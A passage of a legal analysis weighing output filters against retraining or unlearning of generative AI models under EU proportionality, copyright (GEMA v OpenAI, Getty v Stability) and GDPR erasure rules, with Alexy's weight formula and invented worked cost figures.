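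None of these experiments tested a model trained on cleaned data and a filtered service against the same attackers. Anthropic reports how many hours people spent trying to break its filter, while the researchers who clean data report how many tokens it takes to undo their work. Nobody can convert hours into tokens, so any ranking of the two methods has to depend on the circumstances.

A model-level measure is clearly more effective than a filter when attackers can get the weights. It is also more effective when the knowledge is precise, appears in few training documents and is hard to work out from other facts. If the law's aim concerns what the weights contain, a filter does nothing to achieve it.

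A filter works better when the danger comes from the request, as in the image service. It can also cover a novel published last week. Filters may also be better at stopping behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on it. They suspect that cleaning the training data works for exact facts but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

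Filtering and changing the weights can be equally effective on a hosted service if the authority cares only about what users see and the change to the model merely suppresses answers. The Court of Justice has accepted suppression in a related setting. In a 2019 judgment on search engines, quoted in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, it required Google to prevent or at least seriously discourage EU users from reaching certain links by searching for a person's name. It did not require Google to delete the information from storage. If suppression is enough and a filter achieves it while burdening everyone less, the argument for filters succeeds.

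Developers rarely choose just one method. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes a developer that removed duplicates from its training data to reduce memorisation, took out sexual content and personal data, and then gave the model safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, combining data cleaning with circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than either did alone. An authority might similarly order a developer to clean its data and run a filter, and the developer might reply that the filter alone would be enough.

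A court could sensibly treat the filter and retraining as one measure if each stops something the other lets through. In the earlier example, 10,000 attempts to undress someone produce 200 successes with a filter and 20 with a retrained model. If the two fail independently, the filter would stop 98% of the 20 attempts that the retrained model lets through, and on average fewer than one would succeed. The filter alone is then far less effective than the pair, and the order passes the necessity stage. But if the 20 attempts that beat the retrained model also beat the filter, the filter adds nothing, so the authority could still order retraining but would have no reason to require the filter too.

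## Balancing: weighing the remaining harm against the burden

If an order to retrain passes the necessity stage because retraining stops more unlawful pictures than the developer's filter, the court must then decide whether the extra protection is worth the extra burden. If the filter already stops 98% of attempts, the order's added benefit is only the part of the remaining 2% that retraining would stop.

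In the authority's favour, the court would consider how badly each remaining picture hurts someone, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo the damage. Against that, it would weigh the lawful requests that each measure blocks, the cost of retraining and the months it takes, and any useful ability that the model loses. Some of these effects are easier to reverse than others. A reviewer can release a wrongly blocked picture the next day, but nobody can undo the spread of a fake nude or recover the money spent on retraining. The court would also consider the quality of the evidence, because retraining imposes a definite burden even when the authority doesn't know how well the retrained model would work.

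### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy made the best-known attempt to explain how such a comparison works. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from his Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

He takes his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court considered compulsory health warnings on tobacco a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, and the dangers of smoking grave, so the warnings were easy to justify. A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found that the "born Murderer"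 joke did the officer moderate harm at most, which could not justify damages, but that calling him a "cripple" humiliated him seriously enough to justify them.

Alexy expresses such judgments in a formula:

W_ij = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

For an order to retrain, let *i* be the developer's freedom to conduct a business and *j* the rights of the people in the pictures. The terms are then:

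- *I_i* is how severely the order interferes with the developer's freedom, and *I_j* is how severely those people would suffer without the order.
- *W_i* and *W_j* are the abstract weights of the rights, meaning their importance apart from the case. Life outranks general freedom of action, for instance, but many rights weigh the same and cancel out.
- *R_i* and *R_j* are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.
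- *W_ij* is the weight of the developer's freedom, relative to the competing rights, in this particular case.

Alexy gives a light interference the value 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4, and uses the same scale for abstract weights. Reliability is 1 for certain or reliable assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are merely not evidently false. The developer wins if the result is above 1, and the order stands if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the decision to discretion and matters for the division of power between courts and legislatures.

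The reliability terms can determine the outcome of a case. When the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers were only plausible. Alexy reasons that this reduced the value of even a serious danger to public health from 4 to 2, so the ban could stand only if it interfered with liberty no more than moderately.

The Court of Justice does not calculate this way. In *Scarlet Extended* it described the burdens in words and concluded that the filter did not strike a fair balance. It does grade interferences, though. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, cite its judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* for the point that a court must measure how serious an interference is before it can assess proportionality. Alexy says that the real premises of his formula are judgments,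 which the numbers only illustrate. A lawyer can use the formula to check that an argument is complete, but not to predict a ruling.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety regulators use a different rule, which requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

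Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* how ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ordinarily, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs, but under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly higher than the benefits. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The cost may exceed the benefit by a wider margin when the risk is larger.

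The rule has an uncertain place in EU law. In *Case C-127/05* (2007), the Commission objected before the Court of Justice that Britain required employers to protect workers only so far as was reasonably practicable. It cited the preamble of a 1989 directive, under which safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved its case, which left the British rule in force but did not make it a rule of EU law.

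The Commission objected again in 2010, to an international standard for medical devices that allowed a similar comparison. It wanted manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) report in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that the bodies that certify devices then no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough, and that some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

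The Commission's draft of the AI Act also used "as far as possible", but the final version is softer. *Article 9* (European Commission online edition) covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or grade exams. Providers must reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads this as ALARP. That reading is sensible, but the article never mentions gross disproportion, and a regulator could argue that "technically feasible" leaves little room to consider cost.

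Article 9 puts design before controls, but that order does not necessarily favor changing the model over filtering its output. The article refers to the design of the system, so a filter built in from the start might count as design, as it might under *Russmedia*.

### When the cost of retraining counts

According to *Recital 65* of the AI Act's preamble, in the same Commission edition, measures against foreseeable misuse of a high-risk system "should not require specific additional training", although providers are encouraged to consider it. Teichmann takes this to mean that a provider need not retrain the system for every possible misuse, which could be an endless task, but should document the misuses and warn about them.

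The recital gives a developer only limited support for arguing that the legislature thought retraining too burdensome to demand routinely. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no binding rule. This one concerns misuse, not harm from ordinary use, and "additional training" most naturally refers to an existing model, not the developer's next one. An image generator open to the public is also not normally a high-risk system, so the recital would apply only by analogy.

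HSE similarly distinguishes old equipment from new. It accepts that bringing an older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though a partial upgrade still may be. The equivalent for AI would be to let a developer keep its current model behind a better filter while requiring clean data for the next one. HSE also warns inspectors not to enforce a high standard merely because a few companies have adopted it. By the same reasoning, a competitor's retrained model would show that retraining is possible without making it a requirement for every developer.

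It is less clear whether a poor developer is allowed to do less than a rich one. Britain told the Court of Justice that British courts ignore an employer's financial position, but in *UPC Telekabel* the Court approved of letting a company choose measures that suited its resources. A start-up would prefer the second approach, but a person whose photograph it has misused suffers just as much as if a large company had misused it.

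### A worked example

All the figures about the service in this example are invented. An image service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its filter misses 2% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones:

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 unlawful pictures a day

9,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 refused lawful requests a day

The filter refuses about 51 lawful requests for every unlawful one it stops. The best text filters described earlier refuse far fewer.

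The developer could describe the same results as one unlawful picture in every 500,000 requests, and a victims' group could describe them as 7,300 a year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm but doesn't specify whether that is per request or over a year. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the measure that makes its product look safest, and recommend asking for several measures.

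A persistent user changes the picture. Someone who tries 50 times, with a 2% chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the filter always makes the same decision about a given photograph, the user's chance of success is still 2% after 50 attempts. But if the user learns from refusals and the chance per attempt rises to 6% after the first 25, the overall chance is about 87%. Monitoring can cut these chances sharply. If the operator closes the account after five blocked requests, a user with independent attempts has only about a 10% chance of success, at least until they open another account.

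A second filter helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first, just as a filter added to a retrained model helps only if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose the second filter misses 10% of the unlawful requests that reach it and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones. If the two filters fail independently, the service produces two unlawful pictures a day instead of 20, but it refuses nearly 50,000 more lawful requests. If the operator instead blocked a request only when both filters flagged it, mistaken refusals would fall to about 250 a day, but 118 unlawful pictures would get through. HSE cautions against continually adding barriers, since a regulator may require another one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate.

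Now suppose the developer could retrain the model for €60 million and run it for two years without the filter. The retrained model would produce an unlawful picture in 0.5% of attempts to get one. It would also draw bodies less well, which would spoil some lawful pictures.

| | Filter | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful pictures a day | 20 | 5 |
| Lawful requests refused or spoiled a day | 50,000 | 50,000 |
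| Chance of success in 50 independent attempts | 64% | 22% |
| Extra cost | none | €60 million |

If users mind a spoiled picture about as much as a refusal, the burdens on them cancel out. That leaves a cost of €60 million to weigh against 15 fewer unlawful pictures a day, or 10,950 over two years. The cost is about €5,500 for each picture avoided.

### Where the answer changes

The harm from unlawful pictures can be mild or grave. It is mild if they copy a minor cartoon character and the owner loses a small licence fee each time, and grave if they show real people naked without their consent.

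Under Alexy's formula, assume that €60 million is a moderate burden for a large developer, that the cost is certain and that the rights have equal abstract weight. The result then depends on the harm and on how reliable the evidence is that retraining would prevent it:

| Harm without the order | Reliable evidence | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 4 | 8 |
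| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Serious | ½ | 1 | 2 |

For the copied cartoons, the developer may keep its filter however good the evidence is. For the nudes, the order to retrain stands if the evidence is reliable. If the evidence is only plausible, the result is a stalemate, and if it is weaker, the developer may keep its filter. If the developer is a small company that €60 million would ruin, the burden is serious and every number in the table doubles. Even reliable evidence of serious harm then produces only a stalemate.

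Valuing the harm in money gives a similar pattern with a more exact threshold. Retraining passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if avoiding one picture is worth more than about €5,500. If avoiding a copied cartoon is worth €100, the benefit over two years is €1.1 million and retraining costs about 55 times as much, which is surely grossly disproportionate. If avoiding a fake nude is worth €20,000, the benefit is €219 million and retraining is clearly worthwhile. At €2,000 per picture, retraining costs 2.7 times the benefit. It would fail the ordinary test, but ALARP might still require it, because HSE has no fixed multiple at which disproportion becomes gross.

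Court awards give some idea of realistic values, though they vary widely. Gasiola and colleagues mention *Bindl*, in which an EU court awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. In *Russmedia*, a Romanian court awarded €7,000, though this was later reversed. If the harm from a fake nude is valued at €400, the filter is enough, but at €7,000 the developer should retrain the model.

The threshold also depends on how precisely testers know the miss rate. If they sent 1,000 unlawful requests and 20 got through, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. The cost of each picture avoided would then range from about €10,300 at the lowest rate to €3,200 at the highest. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious assessor may deliberately use the worse estimate. Developers might be tempted to test less, because one that ran 100 tests and saw no failures could report a miss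 rate of zero when the true rate was 3%.

### Comparing values that have no common unit

Many lawyers and philosophers would object to weighing harms against burdens at all. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that courts have no rational standards for weighing rights and so do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Others object that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a judge seems to have no common unit for comparing a developer's money with a stranger's humiliation.

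Alexy replies that a judge compares the money and the humiliation indirectly, by how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, which both parties accept as the standard. A rough scale, such as light, moderate and serious, makes this comparison possible. People will disagree about where a case belongs on the scale, but they can give reasons. In the *Titanic* judgment, the court did so without putting a price on dignity.

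Gasiola and colleagues argue that each time a court prefers one right to another, it adds to a ranking that later courts can use, even if nobody knows by how much the first right outweighs the second. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to the balancing critic Niels Petersen, adds that the alternatives critics propose are either unconvincing or proportionality under another name.

These replies succeed against the claim that balancing is always arbitrary, but they are weaker as a defence of the arithmetic. The stalemate in the table, with serious harm and plausible evidence, depends on the three grades being worth 1, 2 and 4. If they were worth 1, 2 and 3, the result would be 1.33 and the developer would win. On Alexy's finer scale of nine grades, which runs from 1 to 256, a burden in the middle of the moderate range is worth 16 and even the least serious of the serious harms is worth 64, so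 the result is ½ and the developer loses. The outcome depends on the scale even though the facts are the same. A rough ranking of harms can settle the cases at the corners of the table, but not the ones in between.

Converting everything into money creates another difficulty, because many small harms can add up to a large one. At the prices used here, 200 copied cartoons count for as much as one fake nude. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects to combining all effects on rights in one index, because the law treats the harm to each right separately. Gasiola and colleagues argue that under the AI Act severity generally comes first and probability only afterwards, since the Act prohibits some practices however rarely they would cause harm. A court that followed this sequence would decide how serious the harm from a single picture is before counting the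 pictures, and a large number of trivial infringements would not by itself justify a €60 million order.

In the middle cases, the result therefore depends largely on who decides and how strictly a court reviews the decision. Under the lenient review in *Fedesa*, a court would probably uphold a legislature's choice of either retraining or filters when neither the harm nor the burden clearly outweighs the other. A regulator acting without a clear legislative choice would need better evidence that retraining prevents enough harm to justify the burden.

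## Copyrighted text stored in the weights

The examples so far have treated the pictures that reach users as the harm, but a copyright owner can also object to a copy that nobody sees. Under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, authors may prohibit reproduction of their works "by any means and in any form". If a model's weights hold a novel in a way that counts as reproduction, even a perfect output filter leaves an unlawful copy in place.

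Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes between whether a developer may train on protected works and whether the finished model is itself an illegal copy. This matters to anyone suing in Europe because many developers train in the United States, where European copyright law generally does not apply, but run the model on European servers or let Europeans download it. A claim about the weights can therefore succeed even if a claim about the training cannot.

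### Nine German songs

GEMA, a collecting society that licenses songs on behalf of German composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". When users simply asked for the words of a song, ChatGPT gave them much of the original text. The Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court found unauthorised copies both inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o and in ChatGPT's answers.

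OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and that their weights only reflect what the models have learned from the training data as a whole. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that texts so long and complex could not have matched by chance.

Some arithmetic shows why chance is such a poor explanation. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token), and gives every possible next word a probability. The chance that it produces a whole text of *n* words is the product of the probabilities of the right words:

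P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a lyric has 100 words. A model that had never seen it might, if it predicted well, assign each correct word a probability of 20%. The chance of producing the exact lyric would be 0.2^100, or about 1 in 10^70. If training had raised each probability to 99%, the chance would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a service that always picked the most likely word would produce the lyric every time. The weights yield only probabilities, as OpenAI said, but probabilities this high are enough to fix a text.

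The court still had to decide whether the lyrics in the weights were a "reproduction" in the legal sense. It relied on the directive's words "in any form" and held that storing the lyrics as probability values made no difference. The court considered it enough that people could perceive the work with technical help, as they do when they play a CD. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the resulting theory that a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request.

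OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing its training data. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a whole text goes beyond analysing it and harms the author's ability to earn money from it.

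The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, to tell GEMA how it had used them, and to pay damages. It found the company at least negligent and refused its request for a six-month grace period. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and was open to appeal, so it does not bind other German courts.

The same court took the same view in July 2026 in a case against Suno, whose AI model generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also discards some detail but still counts as a copy. It found four kinds of infringement involving six compositions: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the songs the model produced. The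 court applied American law to the American training and spent 30 pages explaining fair use. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

### Whether weights can be a copy

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the Munich court misunderstood machine learning and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. Recent Court of Justice case law gives the objection some support. In *Mio/konektra*, a 2025 judgment about furniture, the Court held that infringement requires creative elements of a work to reappear recognisably in the allegedly infringing object, as Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* explains. Nobody could recognise a song by reading a model's weights. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* calls memorisation a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" and asks whether it should be classed as reproduction.

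Nobody could recognise a song by reading the bytes of an MP3 file, so the fact that nobody can read a lyric in a model's weights doesn't prove that the lyric isn't stored there. A better argument for OpenAI is that an MP3 player turns a file into one particular song, while a model's output depends on the prompt. The prompt does supply most of the text when a user pastes in most of a lyric and asks for the last line. But if a user types ten words and receives a 200-word lyric, almost all of it must have come from the weights, unless the service looked the lyric up.

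The Munich court's conclusion is therefore convincing for text that a model recites in response to a simple request. It is less convincing for text that a researcher can extract only with long, carefully built prompts. The judgment does not settle how elaborate a prompt can be before the conclusion stops applying, and that limit determines how much text developers would have to remove.

A week earlier, an English court had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability of copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generated pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question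 with a wrapper-level safeguard, which already gave Getty what it would have got from an injunction.

Getty continued to claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy under British law. But she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the photographs is not one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

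The Suno judgment does not contradict *Getty* as directly as the Freelance claims. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy merely because someone had copied photographs to make it, and did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to rule on a model that could reproduce a protected work on request. GEMA had proved that its case involved such a model. The two courts may well disagree about models of this kind, but a developer that relies on *Getty* in a German court should expect GEMA's evidence to matter more than the English judge's definition.

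### The first case before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU, but it may not do so in the first generative AI case to reach it. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only example, an article about a singer called Kozsó who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a special pool, gave the pool's dimensions and reported public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

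Like Company relies on a related right rather than on copyright in its articles. The 2019 directive gives press publishers this right over the online use of their publications. The Hungarian court asked whether Google had infringed it by training its models on the articles and by answering users' questions.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He added that the text-mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten*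 (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits he placed on the exception. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect texts from obvious pirate sites or break through technical barriers. It must also respect an opt-out, which a website can declare in robots.txt, a standard file of instructions for automated visitors.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the trained model as a separate issue from the copying that takes place before and during training, but leaves the status of the weights uncertain. Szpunar warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes expresses "a provisional view only". If the judges follow his main advice, they will rule on Gemini's answers but not on the Munich court's theory. In a later case, they might hold that the text-mining exception also covers memorised text. GEMA's claim about the weights would then fail unless the developer had obtained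 the lyrics unlawfully or ignored an opt-out.

Gemini can fetch web pages while answering a question and use them to write its answer. The publisher's right protects an article's form of expression, not the facts in it. In the Advocate General's view, an answer can infringe if it reuses that expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Using an article can also infringe if the chatbot got past a paywall or another effective barrier to reach it. Rijo reports that he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

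The provider is responsible for infringing answers if the use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter infringement credibly and effectively. The opinion does not define "adequate", but Cornelißen suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages and a comparison with the original article. These are all wrapper-level safeguards. Changing the weights would do little to help here, because the chatbot reads the article afresh each time.

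Szpunar considers that his interpretation strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests involved. The Court has used this fair-balance test for filters since *Scarlet Extended*. A developer could cite the opinion to support filtering answers, but not as permission to keep a copy in the weights. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026.

### How a developer could obey the Munich order

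The Munich order covers the stored lyrics as well as the answers. A filter deals only with the answers. German courts generally read an order to stop a continuing infringement as a duty to end the unlawful state of affairs, so a company that leaves the copy where it is risks fines. Several other responses are possible:

| Response | Stops users getting the lyrics | Ends the unlawful copy | Main difficulty |
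|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Mostly | No | The lyrics stay in the weights |
| Unlearning | Usually | Uncertain | Suppressed text may come back |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Yes, if the cleaning is thorough | Yes, if the cleaning is thorough | Cost and delay |
| Moving the weights out of Germany | No | Only in Germany | Answers still reach German users |
| Licence | No | Makes it lawful | The rightholder must agree |

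Even for nine songs, a developer who retrained the model would have to find nearly every copy of the lyrics, and popular lyrics appear on many websites, often in fragments. Removing duplicates would also help, because models memorise repeated text more readily than text that appears only once in the training data.

Unlearning looks more promising here than for dangerous biology, because a model can rebuild some scientific knowledge from other facts but can hardly deduce the words of a particular song. The developer also knows exactly which text to remove. But unlearning often only suppresses answers, and the Munich court's reasoning does not show whether suppressed lyrics are still a reproduction. The comparison with an MP3 suggests that they are, since a password-protected recording is still a copy. However, the court identified memorisation from what the model produced in response to simple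 requests, so a claimant would lose its main evidence if the model no longer produced the lyrics.

A filter can make it hard to prove that a model's weights contain a copy of a lyric, since an outsider cannot tell whether the lyric is blocked or absent. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property, a court can order a party to produce evidence it controls if the claimant has already presented reasonable evidence. A judge could use this power to have an expert test the model with its filters off. Without such a test, a good filter may protect a developer from liability for the weights.

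A licence is the cheapest solution for most large developers. German collecting societies such as GEMA must generally license the rights they manage on reasonable terms. An individual novelist has no such duty and could refuse to grant a licence at any price.

### What the 2004 directive allows

The enforcement directive contains its own proportionality rules. Article 3 sets the general standard described earlier, that remedies must be proportionate but also dissuasive. Article 11 lets a court prohibit an infringer from continuing the infringement. Article 10 also lets the court order the recall, removal from the market or destruction of infringing goods, normally at the infringer's expense. Before ordering any of these Article 10 measures, the court must weigh the seriousness of the infringement against the remedy and consider the interests of third parties.

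GEMA obtained an injunction, not an order for destruction, so the Munich judgment does not show how a court would apply Article 10 to a model. It is also unclear whether weights are "goods" under that article. That would be easiest to argue for an open-weight model, which people download much as they once bought software on a disc.

Article 10 also covers equipment, but only if its principal use was to make unlawful copies. Few people use ChatGPT mainly to obtain song lyrics. A claimant who wanted a court to destroy a general-purpose model would therefore have to show that the model is itself an infringing copy, not just equipment for making such copies.

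German law exempts the separable parts of an infringing object from destruction if those parts are lawful, so a court can order one infringing chapter cut from a book and spare the rest. But the lyrics are spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else, and nobody can remove them cleanly. A strict judge might conclude that the whole model must therefore be destroyed, while another might find destruction disproportionate for the same reason.

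### Whether a filter could replace retraining

A developer arguing for a filter would say that GEMA's members lose money when people read lyrics in ChatGPT instead of on a licensed site. If a filter prevents that, the copy in the weights costs them very little beyond a licence fee. At the invented price of €60 million used earlier, retraining to remove nine lyrics would cost about €6.7 million per song. In Alexy's terms, the remaining harm is light and the burden is at least moderate, so the developer wins.

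The developer would also point to the millions of people who use the model for purposes unrelated to music, since Article 10 protects third parties. It could also argue that a blocked lyric has left the market in every sense that matters to a songwriter. Article 10 lists recall and removal from the market alongside destruction, which suggests that the directive is aimed at trade in copies at least as much as at their existence.

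GEMA would reply that this defines the aim too narrowly. Copyright gives authors the right to prohibit copying, and a court that lets a developer keep the copy replaces that right with a compulsory licence. If the aim is to end the reproduction in the weights, a filter is not an alternative at the necessity stage, because it leaves that reproduction in place.

The structure of the directive favours GEMA on this point. Article 12 allows member states to let an infringer pay money instead of facing an injunction or destruction if those remedies would cause disproportionate harm, but only if the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently. Germany has adopted the same condition, and the Munich court found OpenAI at least negligent. It would be odd if a developer too blameworthy to use Article 12 could avoid the same remedies without paying, by arguing under Article 3 that retraining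 is disproportionate.

The small number of songs is also a weaker argument than it seems. A court sees only the works in the claim, but one retraining run can remove any number of works. If a model has memorised a million works, the same €60 million is €60 per work. A developer could defeat every author separately by pointing to a cost it would pay only once. Collecting societies can partly correct for this by suing over a larger part of their catalogue.

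Remedies must also dissuade infringement. Cleaning the data before training is far cheaper than retraining afterwards, but a developer will have less reason to do it if courts always let developers keep finished models and filter their output. The developer can reply that damages would dissuade infringement instead. This holds if the damages exceed what cleaning would have cost, which is unlikely when a court assesses them as the licence fee for nine songs.

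An overly strict rule would harm more than the parties to a case. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy in which mostly foreign multinationals offer licensed AI as a service. Treating weights as copies would increase that risk, because publishing an open-weight model would then mean distributing every work it had memorised. A university that publishes its weights may be unable to buy licences or run filters, as a large company with a hosted service can.

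GEMA has the stronger argument where a court has found that the weights are an unlawful copy and that the developer was negligent. A filter does not end that infringement, and the directive gives a court little room to hold otherwise. Proportionality has more influence on timing. A court could order a filter at once and set a date for removing the lyrics, perhaps when the developer next trains a model. This would cost far less than an emergency retraining run and would still end the infringement. The Munich court refused to allow even six months, so a developer cannot count on such an order and would be wise to negotiate the same terms with the rightholder before judgment.

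## Personal data stored in the weights

The GDPR protects all information relating to an identifiable person, so anyone whose details were in the training data can object to what a model's weights contain. They do not need to hold a copyright, as a songwriter would.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. noyb wanted OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing such claims. By then ChatGPT was searching the web when users asked about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the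 false information might still be in the model.

The true and false parts of the answer call for different remedies. The model had probably learned the home town from its training data, but the murders were probably not stored in it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, explains in *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that models can invent facts about people even when the training data is good. If OpenAI had retrained the model without any text about Holmen, it might have invented something else. A safeguard on the output is a more direct remedy for invented claims, but it may not be enough for facts the model has stored.

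### Duties with and without a cost limit

Someone in Holmen's position can rely on several duties in the GDPR. The text lets a company take its costs into account for some of them but not for others:

| Duty | Article | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data accurate | 5(1)(d) | "Every reasonable step" |
| Correct false data on request | 16 | None for cost |
| Erase data on request | 17(1) | None for cost |
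| After publishing data, tell other companies about an erasure request | 17(2) | Available technology and cost |
| Build data protection into the design | 25 | State of the art and cost |
| Keep data secure | 32 | State of the art and cost |

A developer can therefore cite cost when an authority asks why it did not design a more private model, but the wording of Article 17(1) does not allow that argument when a person asks for erasure. A taskforce of national authorities that examined ChatGPT was similarly strict in May 2024, writing that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the GDPR's rules.

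The right to erasure has other limits. The person needs a ground, such as unlawful processing or a successful objection to the processing. Freedom of expression can also defeat a request, so a politician cannot use Article 17 to make a company remove from its chatbot a corruption conviction that voters have good reason to know about. A company normally has one month to respond, or three in complicated cases, which is very little time to retrain a large model.

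### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a request to erase data from a model's weights makes sense only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained when a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion does not bind courts, but national authorities should take "utmost account" of it.

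Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about the people in the training data. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it. Other models may still have facts about people "absorbed" in their weights. Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the weights, or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions.

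The authority has to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. It should also consider that the model might leak. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

The EDPB counts probabilistic extraction as a form of data extraction, though an ordinary user might never notice it. Suppose a model gives a woman's true address in 1% of its answers about her and a different invented address each other time. Someone who asks once will probably get a false address, but someone who asks 1,000 times will see the true one about ten times and each false one only once, so the true one will stand out.

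Developers can reduce these risks before training by choosing sources carefully and removing personal data. They can also choose a training method that limits memorisation. The EDPB singles out differential privacy, which usually works by adding random noise so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. The guarantee resembles the definition of unlearning given earlier. If *D* is the training data and *D′* is the same data without one record, then for any set *B* of possible models:

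P(training on *D* gives a result in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a result in *B*) + δ

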